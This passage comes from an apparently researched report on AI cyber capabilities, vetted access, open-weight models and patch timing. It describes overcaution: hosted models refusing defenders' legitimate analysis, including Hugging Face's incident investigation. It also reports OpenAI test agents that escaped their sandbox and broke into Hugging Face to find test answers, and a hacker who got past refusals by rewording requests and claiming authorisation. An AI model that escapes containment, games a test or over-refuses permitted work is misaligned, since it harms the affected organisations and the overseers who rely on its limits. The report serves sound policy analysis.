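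Complaints from security staff fit these measurements. Axios reported in August that many defenders were seeing high refusal rates across the leading models. Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, told SC Media that he still used Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly blocked his analysis of exploit code. CAISI rated Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 as similar in cyber skills. The safeguards on newer hosted models therefore left Krell using a model about as skilled as the open-weight one he could have switched to in June.

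Anthropic expected the wide safety margin it gave Fable 5 to cause some frustration. Matt Suiche, who works at the security startup Tolmo, defended the approach in *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, arguing that it is better to start strict and relax the limits later. Anthropic has since relaxed them somewhat with Fable 5.2.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

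In July 2026, refusals hindered an investigation at Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing two of its models on ExploitGym with their cyber safeguards lifted. Agents running on the models escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI says the break-in happened between 11 and 13 July, and that it told Hugging Face on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

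By then, Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion and begun reconstructing it. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the staff first sent the attack logs to leading hosted models. Because the requests contained a large volume of real attack commands and exploit code, the providers' safeguards blocked them. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and used it to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would normally take days.

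The first disclosure didn't name the hosted models. In a later technical report, Hugging Face identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said that they "refused a large part of that work" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). They may therefore have helped with some of it. OpenAI (2026) confirms that Hugging Face was already using open models for the investigation when the two companies got in touch.

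These accounts support the claim that safeguards hampered the investigators, but not that the safeguards helped the attack succeed. In its disclosure, Hugging Face doesn't claim that the refusals prolonged the break-in or say how much time the team lost. The company advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, but adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

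Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has an interest in that advice. It also had the expertise and the computers to run a very large model at short notice. The hospital would have to rent both during an emergency. Vetted access might also have helped, but only if Hugging Face had arranged it beforehand. OpenAI gave the company access through its vetting programme after the incident.

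### What vetted defenders found

Defenders who pass the vetting have found many flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026) reports that about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

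Mozilla provides the best evidence of an actual gain in security, because it fixed what it found. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of Firefox, more than ten times the number it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model, since Mozilla may also have searched harder or learned from its first attempt. But the fixes removed those flaws from every updated copy of Firefox, whichever tool found them.

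The figure of more than 10,000 counts discoveries, not repairs. Anthropic has published more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, which is separate from the partners' work:

| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | Number of vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by Anthropic or outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
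| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

About 91% of the flaws that people checked were real, though the model had overrated the severity of many. The 530 reports include some unchecked ones that maintainers had asked for. By then, 14% of the reported flaws had a patch. Anthropic notes that the usual 90-day deadline for a fix had not passed, and that it may have missed some unannounced fixes. But several maintainers told the company that they were severely overstretched, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

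Firms that scanned their own code repaired it faster than open-source projects did. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities using Opus 4.7, a publicly available model with less cyber skill than Mythos Preview. Anthropic says the repairs were faster mainly because a business can fix its own software, while an open-source project usually has to wait for a volunteer. A restricted model may therefore be less useful to a project without anyone free to write patches than an ordinary model is to a company with programmers.

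OpenAI has published less about the results of its vetted access. It says its researchers used Daybreak Red to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that an attacker could combine to escape the engine's sandbox. This shows what the restricted models can do, but the work was done by OpenAI's own staff, not by outside users with vetted access.

### Who misses out

Anthropic chose its partners based on how much damage an attack on them could do. In June it invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Even if only 200,000 need them, the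 200 or so partners make up about 0.1% of that number.

A small company that makes hospital scanners would have had little chance under that criterion. Since October it has been able to apply through the wider Cyber Verification Program, but someone there has to know about the programme, make the case for access and do the security work afterwards. Many small firms have nobody to do this. They benefit from vetted access only if a larger company fixes a component they use, as when a partner reports a flaw in the image library.

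The volunteers who maintain such libraries can receive reports from restricted models that they cannot use themselves. A maintainer who gets 40 reports in a month might well want a model that can check them and draft the patches. Anthropic supports the Open Source Security Foundation's work to help maintainers with this load, and says it will give priority to maintainers of critical open-source software in future expansions of access. The maintainer of a small library that is critical to only a few products could still wait a long time.

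Organisations outside the United States also depend on the US government's decisions, as Glasswing's foreign partners found in June. A hospital in Lyon or Nairobi could have met all of Anthropic's conditions and still had to wait for the US government.

### What defenders do with open-weight models

None of these groups needs permission to use GLM-5.2. Two companies tested it for defensive work, and eWeek reports their results. Semgrep, which makes code-scanning software, had it look for a common mistake that lets one website user open another's records, for example by changing a number in the web address. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, compared with 37% and 28% for two set-ups of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Semgrep's own specialised system scored between 53% and 61%.

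This score, called F1, falls when a model misses real flaws and when it reports false ones. If a program had 100 such flaws, a model that made 100 reports, 39 of them correct, would score 39%. The hospital's programmers would have to sort out 61 false alarms, and 61 real flaws would remain undiscovered, so a model at that level can help a reviewer but can't replace one.

Graphistry, which makes software for investigating data, tested models on 59 security-investigation tasks. GLM-5.2 solved 28, more than any other open-weight model and as many as some hosted set-ups. Graphistry's own system, using Claude Opus, solved 35. In both companies' tests, a specialised system did better than GLM-5.2, so a defender with a free model may gain more from improving the tools around it than from waiting for its successor. Both companies sell such tools, which is a reason for some caution about the size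 of the advantage.

Saebo and colleagues' results are more favourable to open weights. On the safe tasks whose answers the researchers could check, the three open-weight models succeeded 62% to 68% of the time, more than any hosted model, partly because they answered more often. When the researchers counted only the least risky proofs of concept as safe, Opus 5.5 had a higher success rate than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 66.2% to 63.1%. Opus 5.5 still refused some tasks, but it was right more often when it answered.

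Z.AI points to results in real software. On 18 August 2026, its public register listed 2,436 findings across 269 open-source projects, including 1,097 of high or critical severity. *GLM-5.3* reports that the details of only 53, or about 2%, were public. The other 2,383 were under embargo, kept secret temporarily so that maintainers could prepare fixes. The article doesn't say how many flaws were confirmed or repaired, and outsiders can't check the embargoed findings.

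The register is also weak evidence for what open weights contribute. One company, Clouditera Security, submitted 56% of the findings, and two university laboratories and another security firm submitted most of the rest. The article attributes the totals to a disclosure programme rather than a model. The public couldn't download GLM-5.3 at that point because Z.AI was still withholding the weights. Anthropic uses "disclosed" for flaws it has reported privately to maintainers, so the nearest comparison in its figures is the 65 severe flaws that had both a patch and a public advisory in May.

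Evidence on defenders' use of open-weight models is probably incomplete for the same reason as evidence on attackers' use. A bank that scans its own code on its own machines leaves no record with a provider and has good reason to keep the results private. Hugging Face's case became public because the company chose to publish it.

That privacy is one of the main reasons to use such a model. An unfixed flaw in a bank's payment system is valuable to a thief, so the bank may not want to send the code or the findings to another company. Under its retention rule, Anthropic would keep data sent to its strongest models for 30 days. Hugging Face's logs contained working credentials, which it kept inside its own systems by running GLM-5.2 itself. A contract with a hosted provider can limit how it uses such data, but some organisations may not send it out at all.

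An organisation that runs the model itself also has to secure it. For a firm without security staff, a badly protected server full of vulnerability reports could be riskier than a well-run hosted service.

### Who should have access

According to Baptista and Chen, Z.AI argued at GLM-5.3's launch that advanced tools for cyber defence should be open to small security teams and open-source developers, not controlled by a few providers of closed models. Much supports this argument. A provider's rules restrict only the people who obey them, while attackers can use a reseller or a permissive model. Anthropic itself estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations need such tools, far more than its invitation programme could reach. Vetted defenders can also lose access overnight, as happened in June. A company that decides who may use the best tools can misjudge applicants it has never heard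 of, including the volunteer who maintains the image library.

After the July break-in, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". In *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng argues more generally that openness makes a technology safer by exposing it to scrutiny.

Anthropic and OpenAI first argue that defenders benefit from a head start. If only defenders have a model that can find a flaw, they can fix it before attackers learn of it. Publishing the weights gives both sides the model on the same day, and defenders then have to repair every flaw because an attacker needs only one. Anthropic can also widen access step by step, but nobody can withdraw published weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3's release by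 warning about open-weight models whose cyber skills are at or near the state of the art.

A hypothetical example shows how much a head start could help defenders. Suppose vetted defenders maintain software with 1,000 flaws that only the newest model can find, and they fix 150 a month. If an equally capable open-weight model appears after five months, they will have fixed 750 flaws, leaving 250 for attackers to look for. If the developer had instead published the weights on the first day, attackers could have started searching for all 1,000 immediately. Even if wider access doubled the rate of repair, 700 flaws would remain after a month.

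Software outside the programme gains less, because its maintainers don't get the model during those five months. But attackers don't have it either, so the delay does harm only if they can find the same flaws another way. They often can, so restricting access does real harm, but it seems to do less than giving every attacker the model immediately.

Once an equally skilled open-weight model is available, attackers can download what the vetting was meant to keep from them, while defenders who rely on hosted models still face the restrictions. Kimi K3.1 Pro now matches the skills of Mythos 5, so Z.AI has the better argument at that level, although the cost of running such a large model still keeps some attackers from using it. No open-weight model has shown the skill of GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest range, so restrictions on the strongest hosted models can still protect a lead.

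Z.AI and its American rivals each accept part of the other's case. Anthropic lets Fable 5 find flaws that other widely available models would find anyway. Z.AI gave selected partners a two-week head start with GLM-5.3, and Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI described the approach to Reuters as a kind of Project Glasswing "with Chinese characteristics". The companies therefore disagree mostly about how long the head start should last and who should get it.

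Lawfare calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments concentrate on securing their systems instead. That may be right over several years, but even a short lead over attackers helps defenders who can quickly fix the flaws they find. Mozilla used a restricted model to remove 271 flaws from Firefox in a matter of weeks.

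## Whether patching can outrun exploitation

Mozilla's 271 fixes protect only the copies of Firefox that people have updated. The image library had a corrected version on 10 May, but the hospital's scanner ran the faulty one until November. Whether defenders stay ahead of attackers depends on how long each side's steps take, and language models have shortened some of those steps far more than others. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a fix and install it everywhere. Attackers can look for the flaw themselves, or wait for the fix and work backwards from it to the flaw. The capability lag gives vetted defenders some months with a skilled model before anyone can download a similar one.

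### How much a head start is worth

Suppose a new hosted model, open only to vetted defenders, can find an old flaw in the image library that no earlier model could. Attackers can't find it until an open-weight model of similar skill comes out. In a simple model, the share of systems still exposed on that day is

E = (1/2)^((L − T − F) / h)

L is the capability lag, T is the time defenders take to find the flaw, F is the time maintainers take to release a fix, and h is the time it takes for half of the unpatched systems to install that fix. All four are in days. If the lag ends before the fix is released, every system is exposed and E is 1.

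In the best case, defenders find the flaw on day one and a fix is ready at once. If half of the remaining systems install it every 30 days, a lag of four months allows four halvings, which leaves 1/16 of the systems exposed. A lag of seven months leaves 1/128. If the fix takes 60 days to write, each lag allows two fewer halvings, and the shares rise to 1/4 and 1/32.

The installation rate makes a larger difference than either of these delays:

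| Half of the remaining systems install the fix every | 4-month lag, immediate fix | 7-month lag, immediate fix | 4-month lag, fix after 60 days | 7-month lag, fix after 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.3% | under 0.01% |
| 30 days | 6.3% | 0.8% | 25% | 3.1% |
| 90 days | 40% | 20% | 63% | 31% |
| 180 days | 63% | 45% | 79% | 56% |

The bottom row roughly describes hospital scanners and factory controllers. Even with the longest lag and an instant fix, nearly half of them are still open to attack when the open-weight model arrives. The formula also slightly underestimates everyone's exposure, because it assumes that all systems eventually get the fix. If 5% never do, the exposed share can't fall below 5%, however long the lag is.

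Finding flaws has become fast. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 discovered 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it fixed in all of 2025. But defenders don't find every flaw on the first day. If they find one three months into a four-month lag, they have only 30 days to fix it, and a fix that takes 60 days will be too late.

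Some software projects fix flaws much faster than others. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* says Mozilla did more than a year's usual repairs in 30 days with the help of Anthropic's Mythos model. Volunteers who maintain open-source projects can't work at that rate. By late May they had patched only 14% of the severe flaws Anthropic had reported to them, so 60 days is not a pessimistic assumption for such projects.

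Estimates of the lag mostly agree. The table's columns use AISI's range of 4 to 7 months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines cyber tests into an index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 matches the scores on that index of the best hosted models from 6 to 7 months earlier.

The head start on exploit-building was a little shorter, at about 145 days. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August. If a fix took 60 days to release and the number of unpatched systems then halved every 30 days, about 14% of systems would still have been exposed when the weights came out, even to a flaw that defenders found on the first day.

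These figures apply only to flaws that attackers can't find during the lag. Attackers can find many old flaws with older models or by hand, and they can learn about the others by reading the fixes.

### From a public fix to a working exploit

Once a fix is public, the capability lag in finding flaws no longer protects anyone who hasn't installed it. In the past, the difficulty of building an exploit protected them. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which attackers needed a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 N-days. In 2023, the public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a serious flaw in widely used network equipment, took about two weeks.

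In June 2026 they measured how much language models had shortened this work. They took 18 security patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, shipped in versions 148 and 149, and gave six Claude models the code change and Mozilla's severity rating for each. The models had no internet access and three attempts at each task, and Anthropic's safeguards were off. The first task was to crash the unpatched version in a way that did not crash the patched one, which proves that the model has found the flaw. The second was to turn the crash into an exploit that read a secret file outside the area where web code normally has to stay.

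Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, produced a crash for two of the 18 patches, Opus 4.8 for 11 and Mythos Preview for 14. The models differed more sharply in how many exploits they built. Mythos Preview built eight, Opus 4.8 two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 one each. Mythos Preview produced its first crash after about 12 minutes, its first exploit in just under an hour and all eight exploits within roughly 12 hours.

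The corrected versions of Firefox came out a median of 19 days after the fixes became public. In the fastest case, an attacker with Mythos Preview would have had a working exploit 18 days before the corrected version came out, so users could not have avoided the risk by updating promptly.

The test was easier than a real attack in two ways. The researchers ran the JavaScript engine on its own, without a full browser's other protections. They also told the models which change was a security fix, whereas an attacker has to find it among hundreds of ordinary changes. The eight exploits are therefore a first stage of an attack on Firefox users, though that stage has historically required the rarest expertise.

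Xiao and colleagues then repeated the experiment on Windows, where Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so a model has to compare the finished programs. They chose 21 flaws that let someone with a limited account take full control of a machine. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the flaws within six hours, for about $2,200 in total. It built complete exploits for eight, at about $2,000 each. No other model completed an exploit, though Opus 4.8 came close in several attempts.

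Microsoft rates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, and many administrators use such ratings to decide which fixes can wait. Of the 21 flaws in the Windows test, Microsoft had rated 14 as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a complete exploit for one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. Microsoft's ratings are based on the assumption that attackers are human and have limited time, so organisations that rely on them may postpone fixes for flaws that a model can exploit in an afternoon.

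### GLM-5.3 against six Firefox releases

In June, only vetted users had access to Mythos Preview. In the autumn, Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model could do similar work, this time against the complete browser. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 compromised all six versions of Firefox in the test. In each case it produced a web page that read a file from the visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker, and the visitor only had to open the page. An attacker could have used this to steal saved passwords or login cookies.

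GLM-5.3 had to do more of the work itself than the model in Anthropic's test. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), Mozilla describes security fixes in its public code as ordinary improvements and gives no details of the flaws. The researchers told GLM-5.3 to look for fixes that hadn't yet reached the stable release, and gave it only information that was public on the day each version came out. It then worked without help, identifying the security fixes and choosing which flaws to exploit. Its fastest success took 12 of the 48 hours allowed.

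The six releases, from 156.0 to 158.0.1, cover every version that was current between 17 September and 26 October. A person who always ran the newest Firefox would therefore have been vulnerable to this attack for almost six weeks.

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the whole Firefox project cost over $100,000, including a realistic offline test environment and preliminary trials. A criminal starting from nothing would also have to pay some of that. A similar sum spent on Google's Chrome produced no successful attack. Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. They named Kimi K3.1 Pro as a candidate before its weights came out.

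The six successes are also less independent than they look. Against the most recent versions, every attack combined a flaw from a public fix with an unpublished one, and the researchers mention only one unpublished flaw. They reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. The model needed more than the public fixes because it also had to get past Firefox's other protections. Fixing the unpublished flaw should make the next attack of this kind harder.

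No provider's safeguards intervened, including those on Z.AI's own service, although the researchers described the task only as a security exercise and otherwise behaved as an attacker would. The experiment did not require removing any safeguards from GLM-5.3, so a modified copy would have had no advantage.

### Who loses most from faster exploits

It is tempting to conclude that slow updaters lose the most when exploits arrive sooner. In one sense they lose the least. Suppose a fix and the release containing it come out on the same day, and count how long the average system spends without the fix after a working exploit exists. If the exploit takes X days, that average is

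(h / ln 2) × (1/2)^(X / h)

where h is again the halving time for installation and ln 2 is about 0.69. A month was a typical exploit time in Mandiant's analysis, and a day is close to what the recent experiments achieved.

| Half of the remaining systems install the fix every | Average exposure if the exploit takes 30 days | Average exposure if it takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.5 days | 9 days |
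| 30 days | 22 days | 42 days |
| 180 days | 231 days | 259 days |

Organisations that patch quickly used to finish before most attackers had an exploit, but they lose most of that protection and their exposure grows about 18-fold. The scanner's exposure grows by only 12%, because it was already open to attack for most of the year.

For equipment like the scanner, the falling price of exploits matters more than how quickly they appear. Suppose the scanner's software receives 40 security fixes a year. When each exploit took an expert several weeks, attackers might have built two. At $1,000 or $2,000 each, they might build 20, so the scanner would face ten times as many working exploits over about the same length of time. Xiao and colleagues expect industrial controls, medical devices and household gadgets to become more exposed for this reason.

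Delays before release can leave prompt updaters exposed for longer than their own slowness does. If a fix is visible for 19 days before the new version comes out, and attackers need one day to build an exploit, everybody is exposed for 18 days. If half of the remaining users then update each week, that adds about ten more days on average. Cutting the wait from 19 days to seven would reduce the average exposure from 28 days to 16, even if users updated no faster. Mozilla has moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule, and Chrome now ships weekly too. Ament and colleagues doubt that this is fast enough, since they built their exploits in under two days. They suggest keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship.

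A published fix doesn't protect a machine that can't be updated, and attackers can use it to find that machine's weakness. Withholding the fix would protect the machine only until attackers found the flaw themselves, and would leave everyone else exposed when they did. Because open-weight models are a few months behind hosted ones, attackers would now find many flaws soon anyway. Maintainers are still right to publish fixes, but doing so makes everyone else safer while increasing the risk to owners of equipment that can't be updated.

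This makes a head start for vetted defenders less simple than the first table suggests. When they clear out old flaws, their fixes become public, and attackers can study those fixes using open-weight models that can't yet find flaws as well as the restricted model can. Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws that were still present for anyone running version 149, and attackers could study the repairs. Most of the flaws would be of little use in an attack, but attackers could pick the ones that were useful.

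### What happens as both sides invest more

If models keep improving, attackers and defenders will both find more flaws, and it isn't obvious which side will gain. The best-known theory of this question, from Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), predates the current models and starts with wars over territory. A wall along half a border does little good because the attacker can go round it. Doubling the spending closes the gap and makes the wall far more than twice as useful. More investment on both sides can therefore favour the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

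They find the same pattern in the search for software flaws. Let N be the number of flaws in the defender's systems, A the number attackers find and D the number defenders find, with A and D no larger than N. If the two sides search independently, the expected number of flaws that only the attackers know is

S = A × (N − D) / N

Suppose there are 1,000 flaws, and attackers and defenders put equal effort into finding them. When each side has found 100, defenders will have found about a tenth of the attackers' 100, leaving about 90 that are still useful for an attack. That number peaks at 250, when each side has found 500. It falls back to about 90 when each has found 900, and to zero when both have found all 1,000.

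So better tools should help attackers until each side can find about half of the flaws, and help defenders after that. Nobody knows where today's software is on this curve. Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as with Opus 4.6. That would be strange if Opus 4.6 had already found most of them, which suggests Firefox was still on the early part of the curve in spring 2026. Alternatively, newer models may recognise kinds of flaw that older ones can't, in which case N effectively grows as models improve.

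The formula rests on several simplifications, and the evidence from 2026 bears on most of them.

The assumption that attackers and defenders find flaws independently is doubtful. Older research, including a study by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, suggested that attackers seldom rediscover a flaw that defenders have found. People searching by hand look in different places, but models may overlap more. In the dispute over Fable 5 in June, Anthropic found that models from OpenAI and Moonshot identified the same vulnerabilities as its own. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected automation to increase this overlap and showed that this would favour the defender. Greater overlap would also make a head start more valuable, because vetted defenders would first fix the same flaws that attackers' models were going to find.

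The formula also leaves out the new flaws that programmers introduce as they add code. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than new ones appear. Joshua Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, points out that defenders have an advantage because they control the software and can check it with AI before anyone else sees it. A flaw caught before release never becomes an N-day, since no user has the faulty version.

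The formula's assumption that twice the effort finds twice as many flaws is less of a problem, because Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the general pattern also holds with diminishing returns. They also treat the contest as a single round, whereas in reality vetted defenders get a better model, attackers catch up some months later, and by then an even better model is out. They suspected that adding rounds wouldn't change the pattern but hadn't tested this thoroughly.

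The weakest assumption for the present question is that a flaw stops being useful to attackers as soon as defenders find it. The model covers only zero-days. It has no time for writing a fix, no time for installing it and no patch for attackers to read. A rough extension is to add the N-days that defenders' own work creates. Suppose attackers can turn half of all fixes into exploits, slightly more than Mythos Preview managed with its eight out of 18. Count each N-day by the share of systems that still lack the fix, so that an exploit against a quarter of all systems counts as a quarter of a flaw:

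| Flaws each side finds, out of 1,000 | Zero-days only | With N-days, if 1/4 of systems lack each fix | With N-days, if 1/32 lack each fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 103 | 92 |
| 500 | 250 | 313 | 258 |
| 900 | 90 | 203 | 104 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 125 | 16 |

The general pattern still holds, but the eventual gain for defenders mostly disappears if patches are installed slowly. Even when defenders find every flaw, attackers still have the equivalent of 125 to exploit, more than when each side had found 100. Better models can't lower that number without faster installation or fixes that attackers can't read in time.

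*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies the theory to organisations that are slow to update, and notes that more vulnerabilities already exist than attackers have the capacity to exploit. Attackers' limited time has therefore helped protect a clinic with unpatched machines. Automation that lets an attacker target ten times as many clinics would greatly increase that clinic's risk, and patching 100 of its 300 known flaws would do little to reduce the risk if an attacker needs only one.

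Saxe is more hopeful, because defenders far outnumber attackers and have far more computing power. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, this gives defenders an advantage. If attackers find 300 of the 1,000 flaws and defenders find 600, attackers keep the 120 that defenders missed, compared with 210 if both find 300. Saxe adds that defenders are already losing and so have a strong reason to adopt AI quickly, whereas a skilled team of attackers can get into almost any organisation without it. In this view, the outcome depends on who adopts AI, how and how fast. The clinic is a problem for this argument, because the defenders' computing power belongs mostly to large companies and doesn't help the clinic restart its machines after an update.

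Clem Delangue of Hugging Face argues in an article by The Next Web that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated. Defences are easy to copy, but the record of patching suggests that getting people to install them is hard.

### The surge in disclosed flaws

By summer 2026, defenders' searches for flaws were visible in public records. Software makers publish serious flaws in a shared catalogue, where each gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 high- or critical-severity entries from notable organisations in June, more than three times the highest monthly count before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

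People in the industry called a burst of disclosures of critical flaws in October "Black October". Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, names two of the flaws in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), one called PHP2Shell and another in GitLab, a platform on which companies store and build their software. The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to break-ins were under strain. Lambert thinks this looks like the system working, with more people brought in to repair the internet's software, and expects the rise in disclosed flaws to take a long time to level off.

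The number of disclosed flaws does not measure how many attacks occur or how much damage they do. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) shows that writers use "offense-defense balance" to mean several things, including the cost of attacking compared with defending, the difficulty of each, and the extent of the damage. These can move in different directions. Suppose companies disclose 1,000 serious flaws one year and attackers exploit 50. The next year companies disclose 3,000 and attackers exploit 90. Exploitation has nearly doubled, although the share of flaws exploited has fallen from 5% to 3%. Damage could have risen or fallen, depending on which systems the 90 affected.

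A high count of disclosed flaws mainly means that people are finding flaws and reporting them to vendors. This lets vendors fix old flaws, but it also leaves machines exposed to attacks on publicly known flaws (N-days) until people install the fixes. June's 1,550 entries don't show which effect was larger, because the catalogue doesn't record how many machines were still unpatched when an exploit appeared.

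Exploitation is a better measure of danger, though it covers only some attacks. Hive Security (2026) cites Verizon's latest annual breach report, which found that exploited vulnerabilities had become the most common way for attackers to get in, at 31% of breaches. The rest began in other ways, such as with a stolen password. Perfect patching would therefore have stopped at most about a third of the breaches, and fewer if some of the blocked attackers had switched to another method.

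An exploit leads to a loss only after further steps. Lambert gives the example of Epoch's Firefox experiment, in which the exploit worked but a criminal would still have needed to lure people to the page. The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance at the end of October did cause losses, but Lambert is wary of using it as evidence because the cryptocurrency industry suffered large thefts long before these models existed.

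Some measures of harm rose in the autumn, including Japan's count of data breaches, and Britain's NCSC saw more AI-assisted attacks. This evidence was not yet available at the end of September, when the argument about open weights was most intense.

### The dispute over an open-weight Mythos

When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April, it warned that such capabilities would soon spread and that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Cheng and colleagues explain that the model's skill at building complete exploits concerned the company most, more than its skill at finding flaws. By 29 September, Fasano and colleagues had written that models of this kind "have now arrived". They present the restricted release as a head start for defenders and concede that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders too.

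OpenAI takes a similar position. Its Daybreak announcement describes the window for cyber defence as narrowing, and in June the company started Patch the Planet with the security firm Trail of Bits to help open-source maintainers. Both companies sell restricted access to their strongest models, so believing that restriction is valuable suits them commercially. Their actions are at least consistent with that belief, since finding flaws for volunteers to fix earns them little directly.

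Lambert challenged the warnings a few weeks after GLM-5.3's release. That model had crossed the threshold that made Mythos Preview seem dangerous, but there had been little public evidence of change in over a month. Lambert argued that if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April, the world "would have been more or less fine". There would have been more incidents, but they would have accelerated existing trends rather than caused a sudden jump in risk.

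On 30 October, after the surge, Lambert still largely stood by this argument but was nervous about it. Lambert now expected an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software, and no longer thought "fine" was the right word for it. Lambert also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had described the prospect in measured terms. Lambert now distinguishes between technology companies having to work much harder, which had happened by then, and public infrastructure actually failing, which had not.

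The revision leaves a gap in the original argument. Defenders had been using Mythos Preview for almost five months when GLM-5.3 came out, whereas an open-weight Mythos in April would have come out before any of that work. In the simple model above, with a 60-day fix and a halving time of 30 days, by the time GLM-5.3 came out about 14% of systems would still have been exposed to an old flaw found in April, compared with all of them in April. A quiet September is therefore weak evidence about what an April release would have done. GLM-5.3 also seems somewhat less skilled than Mythos Preview at building exploits, and a month is little time for criminals to learn a new tool.

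The opposite prediction is no better tested. Lambert quotes Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on global problems, as saying in April that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster", and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz as expecting "chaos". Criminals did not get Mythos in April, so nobody observed the result. Something close to it has been available since late August. The attacks known by early December were more frequent and faster than before, but there was no general collapse.

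The phrase "an unwinnable battle" comes from Tom Uren's June 2026 Lawfare newsletter, *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. That week, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. Uren read this as an admission that governments could no longer confine such skills to well-meaning users. He argued that they should plan for a world in which everyone has a Mythos-level model on their desk, and focus on securing systems instead of on export bans and strict safeguards.

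In Uren's main example, a hacker in Addis Ababa with limited skills used two hosted models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. The security firm OALABS obtained the hacker's files and counted more than 1,000 sessions, in which GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The hacker responded by rewording the request and stressing that the work was authorised. Uren thinks an ordinary open-weight model could now do the same job. The case counts against Saxe's expectation that attackers will avoid hosted models because the operators monitor their use.

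The example supports Uren's argument about routine hacking, because the necessary skill is already widespread. It is weaker evidence against restricting the newest models, because the first table shows that systems updated at a reasonable pace can be patched within a few months. Uren is right that such restrictions do little for systems that update more slowly. Restricting models and speeding up patching complement each other, since faster patching means more systems are fixed during each month of capability lag.

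The practical value of a lag depends on how many attacks use flaws that only the best models can find. The autumn attacks seem to have used very few, since the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses involved was new. Against attacks like those, installing patches faster would have helped more than a longer lag. The lag instead protects against a wave of attacks through old flaws that no defender has found. Epoch's Firefox experiment, with its one unpublished flaw, is an early sign that open-weight models can contribute to such attacks.

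## What developers, platforms and governments can still control

The owners of machines decide how quickly to install patches. Developers, platforms and governments can act earlier, on the model itself, at four main points, of which the first is by far the strongest.

| Point of control | Who acts | What it can stop | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to release | The developer | All private use and modification, while the weights stay secret | Equally skilled models from other developers |
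| Licence | The developer | Uses by companies that keep to contracts | Anyone who ignores the licence and is hard to find |
| Distribution | Platforms and hosting companies | Easy downloads of altered copies, and misuse on a host's own computers | Copies on other sites and on private machines |
| Law | Legislators, regulators and courts | Conduct by people and firms within reach | Anonymous modifiers and many foreign developers |

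### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

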